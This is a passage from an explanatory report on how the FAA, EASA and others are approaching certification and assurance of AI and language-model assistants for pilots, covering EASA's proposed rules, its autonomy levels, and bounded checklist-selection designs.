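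Some of the roadmap's context has changed since it was published. The roadmap was framed as part of the work under an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, though the FAA's power to certify aircraft comes from other law. ALUE has also become available and could supply some of the test evidence for language models. The roadmap recommended an incremental approach to AI, starting with low-risk uses. ICAO's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Aviation Safety and Efficiency* (2026), a paper that the United States presented to a regional meeting in June 2026, calls for change "beyond incremental improvements" in the transport system.

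### Europe's proposed rules

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act and contains what EASA calls detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness. These cover AI assurance (including testing and the quality of training data), ethics (including fairness and the use of personal data), and human factors (how people supervise and override the system). On human factors, EASA warns that merely placing a person "in the loop" is not enough.

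EASA classifies AI systems by how much they leave to people. Level 0 software analyses information without interacting directly with a user. Level 1 software assists a person who makes the decisions, Level 2 software can act under human oversight, and Level 3 software may operate with little or no human intervention. A model that answers a pilot's question about fuel would be at Level 1, while the models in *AeroCopilotBench*, which set switches while a captain flew, would be at Level 2.

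The November proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, which include both kinds of assistant. However, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, which reproduces the agency's announcement, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning and leaves generative AI for later. A developer of a chatbot for pilots can therefore see roughly what EASA will want to know, but has no specifications for generative AI yet.

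The proposal is not yet law. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses as of 10 September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal, originally due in 2026, will apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation. EASA's terms of reference list the aircrew regulation among those affected, so that proposal could matter to flight training as well as to cockpit equipment.

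#### The 2026 concept paper

EASA also released the third issue of its AI concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. Concept papers are non-binding guidance on what the agency is considering. In its announcement, EASA (2026) highlighted reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems but did not mention language models. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a commentator's summary of the paper's opening chapters, the paper does include them, and developers could use off-the-shelf language models only after careful evaluation and under strict limits on how critical the function is. In an earlier presentation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, Waller, classed language models as an example of hybrid AI, which combines several techniques.

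The concept paper accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system. It asks developers to declare the conditions in which the system should work, gather evidence for those conditions and manage the remaining uncertainty. For a fuel-rule assistant, the declared conditions might be private aeroplane flights in the United States under 14 CFR, as amended to a stated date. If someone asked about a British helicopter, the assistant would have to detect that the question fell outside those conditions and decline to answer.

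The paper also suggests giving credit for a net safety benefit. If a system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, EASA could lower its required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. An emergency assistant for lone pilots might qualify if trials showed that it prevented more mistakes than it caused. The trials would have to compare it with pilots using their ordinary checklist, since a comparison with no help at all would exaggerate its benefit.

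Developers still lack settled methods for producing evidence that their systems meet EASA's objectives. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that regulators give no guidance on which tools and methods to use. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) presented a draft industry standard for machine learning. Its first issue was to cover only systems that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in service, up to software level C. Language models do not fit easily within that scope because they learn mostly from unlabelled text, and many then go through reinforcement learning.

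### Can anyone assure a language model?

Brooker and Hughes cautiously leave out safety-critical uses, a decision they describe as consistent with the FAA's roadmap. The roadmap does not state that such models can never qualify, but it contains much of the argument for that stricter view.

To assure a system, a designer must define what it should do, show that it does this, and show that it does nothing else that is unsafe. The FAA considers the last step the largest challenge for AI. A language model accepts any sentence and can produce almost any text in reply, so nobody can specify the correct output for every input. Engineers also cannot list every way it might fail, and tests cover only a sample of cases. On this view, a model that composes emergency advice cannot meet the standard for a function whose failure could be hazardous, however well it scores on tests.

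That reasoning is persuasive for freely written advice, but it does not rule out every use of machine learning. The roadmap cites ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system whose developers used machine learning to build its risk models. ACAS X chooses its instructions to the pilot from a short list, such as "climb" or "descend", so they are much easier to specify and test than paragraphs of text.

Supporters of bounded designs would restrict a language model in a similar way. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) says that regulators cannot yet prescribe how to resolve AI's assurance problems "without architectural mitigation", which means designing the surrounding system to contain the AI's errors. EASA similarly prefers declared limits, and the Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* favour building on existing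 certification and starting with lower-risk uses. These general positions do not endorse any particular design for a pilot's assistant.

In the most restricted design, the model reads the pilot's question and selects one of the aircraft's approved checklists, and ordinary software displays the manufacturer's text word for word, so the model cannot invent a step, leave out a condition such as "by day" or change a number. If the aircraft has 60 checklists, there are 61 possible results, counting "no match", and a safety engineer can work out the consequences of showing each one at the wrong time.

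The model can still select the wrong checklist. Showing the approved electrical-fire procedure to a pilot whose alternator has failed would be just as harmful as generating the same steps. The Virtual Co-Pilot sometimes failed to retrieve the right procedure, so restricting its output alone would not have made it reliable. Designers could reduce the danger by displaying the checklist's title and the symptoms it covers, and having the pilot confirm them before the first step appears. Evidence on false engine-fire warnings suggests that some pilots would confirm too quickly.

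Restricting the model also removes much of its appeal, since it could no longer recommend where to divert, as LeRAAT did. Manufacturers want more than document search. Airbus signed an agreement with the French company Mistral AI in May 2026, and Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* names documentation and pilot assistance as early applications. Kairós, which makes a decision aid for crews, states in a product description quoted by Ryan that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". This makes the pilot responsible for the decision, but the pilot may still miss an error.

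In some systems, a simpler, trusted program monitors the AI and takes over when necessary. The FAA also asks why the simpler program shouldn't be used all the time if it can guarantee a safe result. Many airliners already have conventional software that brings up the checklist matching a warning. A language model would be most useful when there is no warning and the pilot can only describe a smell or an unusual noise. In those cases the designer has no simple program to fall back on, and testers will find it hardest to establish which checklist the model should have chosen.
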